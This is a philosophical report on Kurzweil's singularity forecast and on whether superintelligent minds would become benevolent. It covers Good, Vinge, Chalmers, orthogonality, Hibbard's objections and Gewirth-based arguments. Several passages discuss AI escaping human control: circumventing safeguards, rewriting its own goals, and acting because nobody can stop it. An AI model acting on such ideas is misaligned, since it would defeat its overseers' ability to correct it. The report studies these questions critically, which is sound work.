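# The Kurzweilian singularity and the claim that enhanced reason will become benevolent

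## What the singularity and the convergence claim are

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines, or people joined to machines, have intelligence far above the human level and change the world faster than anyone alive today could follow. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist whose books did much to popularize the term, expects it around 2045 (*The Singularity is Nearer*, 2024).

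People often attach the convergence claim to this forecast. According to this claim, minds so much cleverer than ours would also be good, because anyone who reasons well enough sees that they ought to care about others. The claim belongs to moral philosophy rather than to forecasting, and either idea could be true without the other. Machines could pass human intelligence on Kurzweil's schedule and care nothing for people. It could also be true that reason leads every mind towards benevolence, even if no mind ever gets much cleverer than a person.

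### Three ideas called "singularity"

The word "singularity" goes back to the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history. Since then writers have used it for at least three things: machines designing better machines, which design better ones in turn; a point beyond which we can't predict the future; and a merger of people with machines.

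The statistician I. J. Good proposed the chain reaction in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, the better one could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this process an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century and that people would never need to invent anything after that.

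Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes a condition of Good's that other writers tend to omit: the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, had little hope of that. He wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. His own idea concerns the limits of what people can know in advance, and he called the singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He saw four ways it could come about (computers that wake up, networks that wake up, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain) and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He had hoped that improving people would prove clearly safer than building machines, but he gave up that hope because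 evolution has made humans treat competition as deadly, and a creature built from scratch might turn out gentler than an enhanced person.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean the merger of human minds with computers. He expects people to connect the upper layers of the brain's cortex to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and to have extended their minds many millions of times over by 2045. His timetable rests on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that each advance in information technology makes the next one easier. He stresses that he borrows the term from physics only as a metaphor, and he expects growth to remain finite. He thinks this growth will look like a rupture to people who have not enhanced themselves, but that those who have will keep up. *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), the opening chapter of his earlier book *The Singularity Is Near*, describes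 the result as a world "that is still human but that transcends our biological roots".

The mild versions of these ideas support one another, but the strong versions conflict. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, made this point in a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007). He classed Kurzweil by his method of extending smooth curves to predict dates, not by the merger of humans and machines. Suppose someone extends today's curve for computing power to 2099. The forecast is unreliable if Vinge is right that nobody can predict what happens once minds beyond ours are at work, and too low if Good is right that the curve will bend upward once machines do the designing. The conflict also affects claims about benevolence, because anyone who predicts that superhuman minds will be kind, or that they will be dangerous, is predicting the behaviour of minds that Vinge thought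 unpredictable.

### Chalmers's version of the intelligence explosion

Good's reasoning takes up a few sentences. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned it into an argument with premises that an opponent can attack one at a time. He uses three labels. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person. AI+ is one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, stands as far above the cleverest human as that human stands above a mouse. The argument then runs:

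1. People will build AI, within centuries.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So there will eventually be AI++.

Each step includes the condition "unless a defeater intervenes". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban, or a lack of interest. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or the machines would choose not to continue.

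He offers two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, which engineers will eventually be able to emulate. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. The step to AI+ depends on the method used to build the AI. Copying a brain more exactly does not make it more intelligent, but a learning algorithm that reaches the human level can probably be improved further.

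The argument depends most on the step to AI++. This step requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence brings at least an equal proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 percent more intelligent than its maker, intelligence increases a hundredfold in 49 generations. Chalmers names diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. If the gains start at 10 percent and halve with each generation, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above its starting level. Greater speed could make up some of the difference. If the designers' own speed doubles after two years of work, the next doubling takes one year, the next six months, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take only four years in total. Chalmers grants that physics would stop this at some point, but he sees no reason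 to think that human brains are near the limit.

The argument for an intelligence explosion does not address what goals the machines would have. Chalmers makes this gap easier to see when he answers critics who deny that intelligence is a single quantity. He restates the argument with two capacities. The first, *G*, amplifies itself, meaning that systems with more *G* are proportionately better at making systems with *G*. Programming skill might be an example. The second, *H*, is something people care about, such as skill in science. An explosion in *G* brings an explosion in *H* only if *G* "loosely tracks" *H*, which means that for any level of *H*, some level of *G* is high enough to guarantee it. Chalmers finds this more plausible for science than for happiness, and he suspects that some measures of intelligence correlate poorly with wisdom.

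The same reasoning applies when *H* is benevolence, though the fit is rough because benevolence is more a disposition than a capacity. Superintelligence leads to benevolence only if reasoning ability tracks benevolence. The argument for an intelligence explosion gives no reason to think that it does, so that link needs a separate argument.

### The terms of the dispute

A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps to achieve another goal. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of filing a tax return. Most adults aim to file one, but hardly any want to do so for its own sake. They want to stay out of trouble so that they can get on with other things. For most parents, spending an evening with their children is a final goal, and they would find it odd to be asked what it is for.

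*Instrumental rationality* is skill in choosing means to given ends. It includes prediction and planning, but not the choice of ends. Two people could be equally good at planning, even if one is planning a party and the other a burglary. Bostrom, a philosopher, uses "intelligence" in roughly this sense. Other philosophers use "reason" more broadly, and would call some goals irrational in themselves, however well the agent pursues them. Much of the disagreement about whether reason leads to kindness comes from people using the word in these two senses.

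*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of what anyone thinks or wants. If every pupil and teacher at a school approved of tormenting an unpopular child, a realist could still hold that the tormenting was wrong and that they were all mistaken, much as they might be about the date of a battle. On the rival views, the wrongness depends on somebody's attitudes.

*Motivational internalism* is the view that sincerely judging an act to be right always gives a person at least some motivation to do it. Suppose a man agrees that he ought to visit his sick father in hospital and has a free afternoon, but feels no motivation to go. An internalist concludes that he doesn't really believe he ought to go, while an externalist thinks he may believe it and just not care.

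Finally, *benevolence* means caring about the welfare of others for its own sake, so a benevolent agent has the welfare of others among its final goals.

### The convergence claim and two weaker claims

The convergence claim is that agents who start with different final goals would all come to care about the welfare of others for its own sake if they reasoned well enough. The claim is conditional, so a clever and cruel person does not refute it outright, because an advocate can answer that this person has not reasoned well enough yet. But if an advocate gives that answer every time, no evidence could refute the claim. The claim is also about final goals, which makes it much stronger than a claim about behaviour.

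Realism and internalism support part of the convergence claim. If there are moral truths that favour benevolence, reasoning uncovers them, and anyone who grasps a moral truth is motivated by it, then a good enough reasoner will have some motivation to be benevolent. But that motivation must also be strong enough to override the agent's original goals, and internalists claim only that it exists.

The convergence claim is different from the observation that clever agents often benefit from cooperating, though people easily confuse the two. A shopkeeper may give correct change only because cheating would lose him customers, without caring about them. In a more advanced case that Bostrom describes, an agent that others cannot trust misses out on good deals, so it may have reason to rewrite itself to adopt promise-keeping as a final goal and let its partners check that it has done so. This would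 make the agent reliable but not kind, because it would still have no reason to care about anyone with whom it has nothing to trade.

The difference between self-interest and benevolence shows when one side is much stronger, as a superintelligence would be. Vinge attributes to Good a "Meta-Golden Rule": "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." Vinge could not find where Good had written it. He called it a wonderful, paradoxical idea and reported that most of his friends did not believe in it because the payoff is so hard to state. Their objection is sound if self-interest is the only motive, but a benevolent agent needs no payoff to follow the rule.

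The other weaker claim is that people can build AI to be kind. If designers know how to choose a system's final goals, they can choose good ones. In Chalmers's terms, the power to create benevolent systems would then grow with ability, but the systems would be benevolent only if designers used that power. Someone who rejects the convergence claim can accept this, and has more reason to work on it because they don't expect enhanced reason alone to make AI kind.

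### Three positions and four questions

Kurzweil holds the inheritance claim, that enhanced and artificial minds will share human values because they grow out of human civilisation. He expects AI to become "an extension of ourselves" rather than a competitor. But the inheritance includes human faults. In 2005 he wrote that the singularity would also amplify people's ability to act on their destructive inclinations, which suggests he does not think intelligence removes those inclinations.

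In this report, rationalists are those who hold the convergence claim. Their view goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held, in Chalmers's summary, that a fully rational being would also be fully moral. Some rationalists argue from moral truths that reason discovers, others from what consistency requires of any reasoner. Neither argument depends on the new minds descending from humans, so the claim would also cover an alien or a machine with no human past.

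The opposing view is that intelligence can serve any goal. Bostrom calls this the orthogonality thesis. People usually trace it to David Hume, who thought that belief without desire moves nobody to act. Its defenders argue that intelligence alone gives no assurance of benevolence, though they do not predict that superintelligent minds will be cruel.

Four questions divide these positions. The first is whether human minds will be enhanced as Kurzweil forecasts. Much of his case depends on this, but the other two positions do not. The second is whether moral insight can change an agent's final goals, on which rationalists and defenders of orthogonality directly disagree. The last two are empirical: whether more intelligent people are more benevolent, and whether more capable AI systems behave better. A pattern among people may reflect their shared biology rather than the nature of reason, because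 human minds, as Bostrom points out, form a small, tight cluster among all possible minds. AI systems lie outside that cluster, but their makers train them to behave well, so their good conduct may result from that training.

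## Kurzweil's case: enhanced minds that keep human values

Kurzweil argues that people will merge with machines and become vastly more intelligent, and that the merged minds will keep human values. He supports the forecast about merging and intelligence with measured trends and arithmetic, but he bases the claim about values mainly on the new minds' human origins.

### The law of accelerating returns

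The forecast starts from a feedback loop in which engineers use computers to design better computers, so each generation helps the next arrive sooner. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) extends this to evolution in general. He argues that each stage supplies better methods for creating the next, so the rate of progress grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period. He counts technology as a continuation of biological evolution. On his timeline, the first cells took billions of years to evolve and *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, while the World Wide Web spread worldwide in about a decade.

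He thinks people underestimate such growth because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. He gave the Human Genome Project as an example in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, a Council on Foreign Relations interview from about 2017. After seven years the project had collected 1 percent of the genome, and critics said it would need 700 years. But the output was doubling every year, and 1 percent is only seven doublings from 100 percent. By his account the project finished seven years later.

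No single technology can sustain exponential growth, because each follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off. Kurzweil claims that a new method takes over when the old one nears its limit. He counts five such paradigms in computing: electromechanical calculators like those used in the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, describes only the fifth. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

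Kurzweil plotted the computing speed that $1,000 bought for 49 machines from across the twentieth century. Speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He attributes this acceleration to people spending more on improving computing as it gets more useful for its price.

He turns both loops into a small model. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers and *V* the computing power that a fixed sum buys. He assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, and that *W* grows at a rate proportional to *V*. Then *W* grows at a rate proportional to itself, which is exponential growth. Next he adds *N*, total spending on computing, which also grows exponentially, and lets *W* grow at a rate proportional to *N* times *V*. The growth rate of *W* then rises exponentially too, which Kurzweil calls double exponential growth.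 The solution he prints simplifies to an exponential of time squared, which is slower, but the equations he starts from do produce a double exponential. The curve he fits to the old machines has this double exponential form. On that curve, $1,000 bought one calculation every 28 hours in 1900 and about 2.5 billion calculations a second in 2000.

Critics often object that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it does when rabbits fill a new habitat. Kurzweil answers that technological growth depends on human ingenuity and the tools technology has already produced, which don't run out as grass does. He accepts that matter and energy ultimately limit computation, but he doesn't expect to approach that limit this century. His assumption that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of useful knowledge seems a more serious problem. If discoveries get harder once the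 easy ones are gone, the same loop produces slower growth. Chalmers raised this problem of diminishing returns about intelligence.

### Twenty thousand years of progress in a century

Kurzweil thinks the law also applies to technical progress as a whole. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) estimates that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. He concludes that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000.

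The sum is easy to check. Set the rate in 2000 at one year of progress per calendar year. By 2010 the rate is 2, by 2020 it is 4, and by 2100, after ten doublings, it is 1,024. If each decade counts at the rate it ends with, the century holds 10 × (2 + 4 + ... + 1,024) = 20,460 years of progress. This overstates the total, because the rate reaches its closing value only at the very end of each decade. If the rate climbs smoothly, the total is (10 / ln 2) × (1,024 − 1), or about 14,800 years. Kurzweil's other figures also match the count at closing rates:

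| | Kurzweil's figure | Decades at closing rate | Smooth growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in the twentieth century | 20 years | 20 years | 14 years |
| Progress in the twenty-first century | about 20,000 years | 20,460 years | 14,800 years |
| Calendar time for the next 100 years of progress, from 2000 | 25 years | 25 years | 30 years |

Kurzweil's claim that this century will bring roughly a thousand times as much change as the last holds on both counts, since the ratio is 1,024 in each. He also says that the acceleration is itself accelerating, in which case the later doublings would each take less than a decade and the total could pass 20,000 even with smooth growth.

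Calculations per second are easy to count, but it is unclear what a year of technical progress consists of. Kurzweil measures the pace by the time between milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, and finds that the gaps shrink steadily towards the present. To show that he didn't pick convenient milestones, he combines fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and gets the same pattern. But everyone who makes such a list lives at its recent end, and may consider recent events more important than equally large ones in the distant past.

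### From computing power to a merged mind

In 2001 Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power so that he could date his predictions. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and by 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶, or 20 million billion, calculations a second. On his curve, $1,000 would buy this much computing power around 2023, and the power of 10 billion brains combined by about 2049.

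The estimate could be badly wrong without moving the dates much. Kurzweil reckoned that if the brain needed a thousand times more computing, the dates would slip by about nine years, and that a factor of a million would delay them by 17. The dates are far more sensitive to the growth rate. In his 2024 book he reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005, and he gives a doubling time of about sixteen months, longer than the one year he reported in 2001.

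Kurzweil thinks an intelligent machine needs the right software as well as fast hardware. In 2001 and 2005 he expected to find that software by reverse engineering the brain. Engineers would scan it in fine detail, work out what each region computes and write programs that do the same. He predicted that by around 2030 billions of nanobots, robots the size of blood cells, would do the scanning as they travelled through the brain's capillaries. He thought the job manageable because the genome, which sets out the brain's initial design, comes to only about 100 million bytes without its repetitions. Experience then makes the brain more than ten million times as complex, but engineers can understand how it works from the design without the memories. He cited Lloyd Watts's working software model of part of human hearing as an early success.

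AI has since advanced largely by another route. In the introduction to the 2024 book, Kurzweil credits new algorithms and large bodies of data, and points to language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Since 1999 he has predicted that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge who exchanges text messages with it can't tell it from a person. He repeated the date in a podcast with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis. According to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said there that 2026 would bring "a lot of things that remind us of AGI" (artificial general intelligence) but that people would not yet be convinced. TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil*, a profile with remarks from 2026, gives his definition of AGI as expert ability across thousands of fields.

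Kurzweil places the merger next, in the 2030s. The mechanism he described in 2001 again uses nanobots, which would sit close to neurons, read their signals, and trigger or suppress their firing. This would add new connections to the brain, including connections to computers outside it. He noted that scientists at the Max Planck Institute had already built transistors that could detect and trigger the firing of a nearby neuron, and had used them to control the movements of a living leech.

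Once people have such links, the biological part of the mind stays the same size while the artificial part keeps doubling. Kurzweil expects the artificial part to have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part by the time the links are in use, and the whole mind to have grown many millions of times over by 2045. Going from thousands to millions takes about ten doublings, which is ten years at one doubling a year or a little over thirteen at one every sixteen months. The 2045 date therefore holds if the links work by about 2035 at the faster rate, or by about 2032 at the slower one.

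### What the forecast assumes

The forecast depends on four assumptions.

1. The trend lasts. Computing has to keep getting cheaper at an exponential rate for about two more decades, and a new technology has to take over if the present chips reach their limits.
2. Computing power yields intelligence. Researchers have to find methods that turn cheap calculation into general ability, and more calculation has to keep bringing more ability. Kurzweil passes easily from a millionfold gain in computing to a comparable gain in intelligence, but the second does not follow from the first.
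3. Brains can be linked to machines. The links have to carry enough information to extend thought, and healthy people have to find them safe enough to want. BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be* notes that the forecast would need a far better understanding of how people could merge with technology.
4. People merge before machines outrun them. Kurzweil's own dates leave a gap here. He expects human-level AI in 2029 and the links only in the 2030s, and he wrote in 2001 that a computer which reaches the human level "will necessarily soar past it".

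The fourth assumption bears most directly on values. During the gap, the most capable minds would be machines that are not yet part of any person, so whatever keeps an enhanced person humane could not affect them.

### Why Kurzweil expects a good outcome

Kurzweil is optimistic mainly because AI comes from people, though he has never promised that things will go well. In the 2024 book he writes that if humanity fails to meet the challenges ahead, its survival is in question. In *The Promise and Peril of AI*, an essay for TIME, Kurzweil (2024) argues that AI grows out of the human economy and so will reflect human values, "because in an important sense it will *be* us". He had told his audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that it was "not an alien invasion". He regards AI as another tool that people make to extend their reach, and he expects them to eventually take it into their own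 brains.

He also trusts the market, because each step towards superintelligence has to find buyers, which gives developers strong incentives to make AI that solves people's problems. He had seen this pressure at one of his companies, which sold speech-recognition software. Each slightly more intelligent version sold better than the last, and the company could not give away software that was two versions old.

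This is a good reason to expect useful AI, but a weaker reason to expect benevolent AI. Markets reward what the buyer wants, and a buyer may want something that harms other people. Kurzweil himself notes that a drone that brings medicine to a cut-off hospital could later bring a bomb. He also grants that superintelligence would be so valuable in war and business that states have strong incentives to race for it, and that they may neglect safety in the race. Competition also makes it hard to stop. In 2001 he wrote that giving up technological progress would be "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations.

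Another of his reasons is that no small group controls AI. In a 2014 essay for TIME, he contrasted films in which a few people fight over "the AI" with the real world, where one or two billion people already used it. He expected AI to enhance nearly everyone's mental abilities within a decade. In the 2024 essay, he presents wide access more as a goal than a fact, and he ends by urging people to spread AI's powers widely so that the results reflect what all of humanity cares about, not only what a few owners want.

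Finally, he thinks that societies learn. He cites the long decline in violence that the psychologist Steven Pinker has documented, and the absence of nuclear war since the civil-defence drills of his own childhood. In both TIME essays he calls better governance and social institutions the most important means of keeping AI safe. His model is the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists drew up guidelines for work on recombinant DNA. In 2014 he counted 39 years without a significant accident or abuse. In 2017 he attended a similar conference on AI, which produced principles that he thinks have influenced laboratories and governments.

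The comparison with biology only partly supports Kurzweil's case. The biologists wrote rules for laboratories that handled organisms, which could not read the rules or plan around them. Kurzweil concedes that people will be unable to understand most of a superintelligent AI's decisions, even if it explains them.

Kurzweil expects good results because of where AI comes from, who uses it and how they govern it. None of these reasons depends on intelligence making anyone kinder. He says the new methods "will enhance our intelligence regardless of our values", which is why he thinks they can serve both good and bad ends. A rationalist, by contrast, would expect the added intelligence to improve our values.

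### What would keep the values human

The inheritance claim is most plausible for a person who has added a little computing to a mostly biological brain. But Kurzweil expects human thinking to be largely nonbiological by the late 2030s, and he himself asks where human decision-making will be then. In 2024 he answered that the line between humans and AI is too unstable to rely on, and that people should concentrate on making AI systems safe and aligned with humanity's wellbeing. That is sensible advice, but it means that descent from humans is not enough, because someone still has to give the nonbiological part good values.

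Kurzweil's earlier work suggests one way human values could carry over to machines. If engineers copied the design of the human brain, the machines would begin with something like human minds, and a faithful scan of a kind person would presumably produce a kind machine. In 2001 he expected machine intelligence to develop from human intelligence in this way, and he called the nonbiological forms "derivative of biological design". The argument became much weaker when AI advanced without copying the brain. Language models learn from human writing and may well pick up human values from it, but that writing contains cruelty as well as kindness, and a system can learn to describe a value without holding it.

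The other possible safeguard is gradual change. Kurzweil imagines replacing his neurons with artificial ones, a few at a time. After each operation he feels like himself, and his friends agree. He compares a person to the pattern water makes flowing around rocks, which persists although the water is always new. (He sees a problem with this, because if someone copied him while he slept, he would not accept the copy as himself, even though it had the same pattern.) If a person's values belong to the pattern, they could survive the move to a new material.

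But he expects the pattern to grow millions of times larger, and many small changes can add up to a great one even if nobody notices any single step. In *Ray Kurzweil*, an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he described the singularity as the time when computers "change our view of what's important and change who we are". He wrote in 2001 that many if not most human goals concern the body: feeding it, protecting it, making it attractive. In 2005 he added that future machines would have far more durable bodies and that some of their emotional responses would be redesigned to suit. If human concerns depend so heavily on having a fragile body, minds without one might come to want quite different things and find it harder to sympathise with creatures that still get hurt.

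Kurzweil says that "future machines will be human", but in his 2005 account the quality that will remain unmistakably human is the drive to go beyond present physical and mental limits. A machine bent on conquest would have plenty of that drive, so machines could be human by his definition and still lack every value that makes people want the future to be human.

Kurzweil addresses this more directly in an imaginary conversation at the end of the book's first chapter. Molly, a woman living in 2004, worries that the machines will want the matter and energy that her body uses. Kurzweil replies that he expects the new intelligence to have "great respect" for its biological heritage. He adds that the whole biosphere makes up less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, so the machines would give up very little by preserving it, much as people try to preserve the rain forest.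 Molly answers that people have not done a wonderful job with the rain forest. Her reply is fair, because the small sacrifice protects her only if the machines care about her at least a little, which the argument had to establish.

### Hibbard's two objections

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard agreed with Kurzweil about the technology's promise but thought he had neglected its dangers. In *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, Hibbard (2005) responds to the claim that AI will reflect our values because it will be us by asking, "But which of us?" His answer is the wealthy and powerful first, and everyone else later if the wealthy and powerful allow it. Without regulation, he expects the gaps in intelligence between people to become wider than the gap between people and their pets, while people keep all their competitive instincts. The less intelligent would then get about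 as much respect as pets do now. Hibbard also finds Kurzweil inconsistent. Kurzweil preferred an open market to secret government programmes as a way of giving AI human values, yet in the same year he and the computer scientist Bill Joy argued against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus.

Kurzweil's best answer to the first objection is that information technology gets cheap very quickly. He likes to point out that a $75 smartphone in Africa has computing power that would have cost a trillion dollars around 1960. But even if poorer people get each technology soon after richer people do, the inequality between them can stay large. Suppose one person can spend a thousand times as much on enhancement as another, and the price of computing halves every year. In about ten years the poorer person can afford what the richer one has now, but at any given moment the richer person still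 has a thousand times as much computing. Hibbard is worried about this gap, and Kurzweil's answer addresses only the delay. Nobody knows how much difference a thousandfold gap in computing would make to intelligence, so it is unclear how much the gap would matter.

Hibbard also disputes Kurzweil's view of safeguards. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that no purely technical strategy could deal with dangerous AI, "because greater intelligence will always find a way to circumvent measures" that a lesser intelligence devises. Hibbard replies that this does not hold if designers build the greater intelligence so that it does not want to circumvent the measures. He admits that some people will build machines without such values. He proposes using well-designed AI to help detect and eliminate those machines, and notes that Kurzweil recommends the same kind of defence against dangerous biotechnology and nanotechnology.

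Hibbard is right that Kurzweil's argument covers only machines that already want to escape control. Kurzweil could still answer that choosing a machine's wants is a measure devised by a lesser intelligence. The designers may choose badly or fail to instil what they chose, and they may be unable to detect either mistake from the behaviour of a mind they do not understand. Kurzweil also expects machines to be able to read and change their own source code, so the original wants might not last. He could also reply that people who enhance themselves by merging with machines would no longer be the lesser intelligence, but this again assumes that they merge in time.

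By 2024 Kurzweil had moved some way towards Hibbard's view. He calls for AI systems aligned with human wellbeing, and he describes "eliciting latent knowledge" as a promising line of research. Researchers in this area look for ways to make an AI report everything relevant that it knows instead of what it thinks people want to hear. He still ranks human institutions above any technical method. Whether Hibbard's approach could work depends partly on whether an agent keeps its original final goals as it becomes more intelligent. Rationalists and defenders of the orthogonality thesis disagree about that too.

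### Evolution and love

Kurzweil comes closest to the convergence claim when he writes about the purpose of life. In the 2001 essay he says that evolution moves towards more complexity, knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and other "subtle attributes such as love". He observes that people have described God as having all of these without limit, so evolution moves towards that ideal without ever reaching it. He calls freeing thought from its biological limits "an essential spiritual quest". A reader could easily conclude that minds become more loving as they become more intelligent.

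The passage supports less than that, because it describes the direction of a long historical process and leaves open what a single mind would conclude if it reasoned well. It lists love and intelligence together, but Kurzweil gives no reason why one should lead to the other. He also warns that such talk of destiny and spirit describes the end result and is "not the basis for these predictions", which come from his work on technological growth. A few pages earlier, he says that people often seem not to agree on what human values are and will have to work hard to make the new technologies serve them, work that would be unnecessary if evolution were certain to produce love.

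In 2005 he also predicted that machines would acquire the "emotional and moral intelligence" of the human brain. He explains the emotional part as the ability to understand emotions and respond to them appropriately. A good nurse and a successful con man both have this ability but want to use it for different ends. His own law doesn't account for that difference. He says evolution increases "order", which he defines as how well information fits a purpose, and in biological evolution the purpose is survival. Order can therefore increase without the purpose becoming kinder.

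## The case that a good enough reasoner would reject harm

Kurzweil gives no reason why greater intelligence should make a mind kinder, but rationalists try to supply one. Some argue from the logic of acting for a purpose, or from the insight that nobody's welfare counts for more than anyone else's. Others argue from what it takes to understand pain, or to survive among other clever agents. Not all of these arguments lead to benevolence, because an agent can respect people's rights or keep its bargains with them without caring about them.

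### Gewirth's argument from consistency

The philosopher Alan Gewirth, in *Reason and Morality* (1978), tried to show that any agent who denies other agents' basic rights contradicts itself. He assumes nothing moral at the start. Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, lists the main steps, following a summary by the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld. In plainer words they run:

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose.
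2. I regard that purpose as good, in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
3. I need freedom and well-being to act for any purpose at all.
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. So I must hold that I have a right to them, which means that others ought not to interfere with them.
6. My ground for claiming this right is that I am an agent with purposes, so other agents have the same right on the same ground.
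7. So every agent has rights to freedom and well-being.

The steps use "I" because they concern what an agent must accept from its own point of view. Gewirth claims only that whoever acts for a purpose treats it as good, not that having the purpose makes it good. A burglar who breaks into a house for money, for example, needs to be alive and free to move to carry out this plan or any other, so he can't be indifferent if the householder locks him in the cellar. Gewirth thinks the burglar must hold that the householder ought not to do this. But the burglar's only ground is that he is an agent with purposes, which is also true of the householder.

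Critics mostly attack step 5. Bernard Williams, in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), objected that an agent can want others to leave it alone without thinking that they have a duty to. The burglar may see the situation as a contest in which the householder has good reason to lock him up and he has good reason to escape. A chess player needs her king for every plan she could make, but she doesn't think her opponent ought to spare it. If the burglar never claims a right, there is no right for step 6 to extend to other people.

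Beyleveld answered such objections in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991). He argues that an agent cannot stay neutral about losing what it needs for everything it does. If the burglar grants that others may take away his freedom, he grants that he may have to do without it, which conflicts with his judgement in step 4 that he must have it. Beyleveld adds that the right in step 5 rests on the agent's own purposes, and the agent need not expect anyone else to be persuaded by it. It becomes a moral right only when the agent sees that the same reasoning applies to every other agent.

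This shows that the burglar must oppose interference, but the chess player also opposes the loss of her king, and that gives her opponent no reason to spare it. The problem is that "ought" can mean two things. If "they ought not to lock me up" only means "my purposes require that they don't", then step 6 only commits the burglar to accepting that the householder's purposes require him to stay out of the house. He can accept that and still break in. If it means that others have a reason to leave him alone, the argument would give him a reason to leave the householder alone, as Gewirth wanted, but the burglar's needs alone do not show that others have such a reason.

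A computer-checked version of the argument makes this gap easier to see. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, wrote Gewirth's steps in a formal language and had a proof assistant, a program that checks every inference, confirm that the conclusion follows. To get that result they had to add premises that Gewirth had left out:

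- If an agent must regard something as good, and the thing is possible, then it ought to come about.
- If something ought to come about, then it ought to be possible.
- Someone interferes with an outcome exactly when that outcome cannot come about.

With these premises added, the step from needing freedom to having a right to it is valid. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the problems they fixed as minor, and say they are testing the argument's logic, not defending the theory. But Williams denies the first added premise. In their formal language, "good" always means good for a particular agent, while "ought" isn't relative to any agent, so the premise turns one agent's need into a demand on everyone. The premise about interference is also strange, because it implies that a drought that makes someone's well-being impossible must be some person's doing. The proof is valid, but a critic who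 rejected step 5 can reject the new premises for the same reasons.

Another argument from consistency does not mention rights. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) gives the example of a man who steals a watch from an open display because he would like a new one and can get away with it. Reasons do not depend on who has them, so if these reasons justify his theft, they justify the same theft by everyone else to whom they apply. But if all those people stole watches, he could not expect to get away with it, so he can't consistently treat his reasons as justifying the theft.

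This argument works well for an ordinary thief, who is one of many, but less well for a superintelligence whose reason is that nobody on Earth can stop it. That agent can accept that anyone in its position may do the same, since nobody else is in its position. A defender may reply that an agent must state its reasons in the most general form it would accept, so that it can't exempt itself by adding irrelevant details such as its name. But the superintelligence's power is relevant, because its plan works only if nobody can stop it.

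### Kornai's plan to bind AI with a proof

András Kornai, a mathematical linguist, wants to use Gewirth's argument to restrain AI because he thinks no physical safeguard could be reliable enough. Based on his estimate of the danger, a safeguard must allow no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations, whereas the best physical measurements are accurate to about 12 digits. Mathematical proofs can be more reliable if they are short and checked by machine. No intelligence, whatever its abilities or goals, can square the circle with ruler and compass. Kornai hopes to show with the same certainty that AI must respect the freedom and well-being of other agents.

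Kornai compares violating rights to squaring the circle, which is impossible. But violating rights would only be inconsistent, and agents can act inconsistently. Kornai recognises this problem, and gives the example of someone who eats a slice of cheesecake knowing he shouldn't. He also worries that an AI might not recognise people as agents. Few people worry about the freedom of a goldfish, and human beings have often denied the rights of their enemies by declaring them subhuman.

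Kornai's answer to the cheesecake problem relies on selection among AIs. He hopes someone will prove a further theorem showing that no system of reasoning can be more powerful than its rivals unless it also proves Gewirth's principle. The most capable AIs would then accept the principle and restrain the rest. He admits this is speculative. Even such a theorem would establish only that the strongest AIs could derive the principle, and whether they would obey it depends on how they are built.

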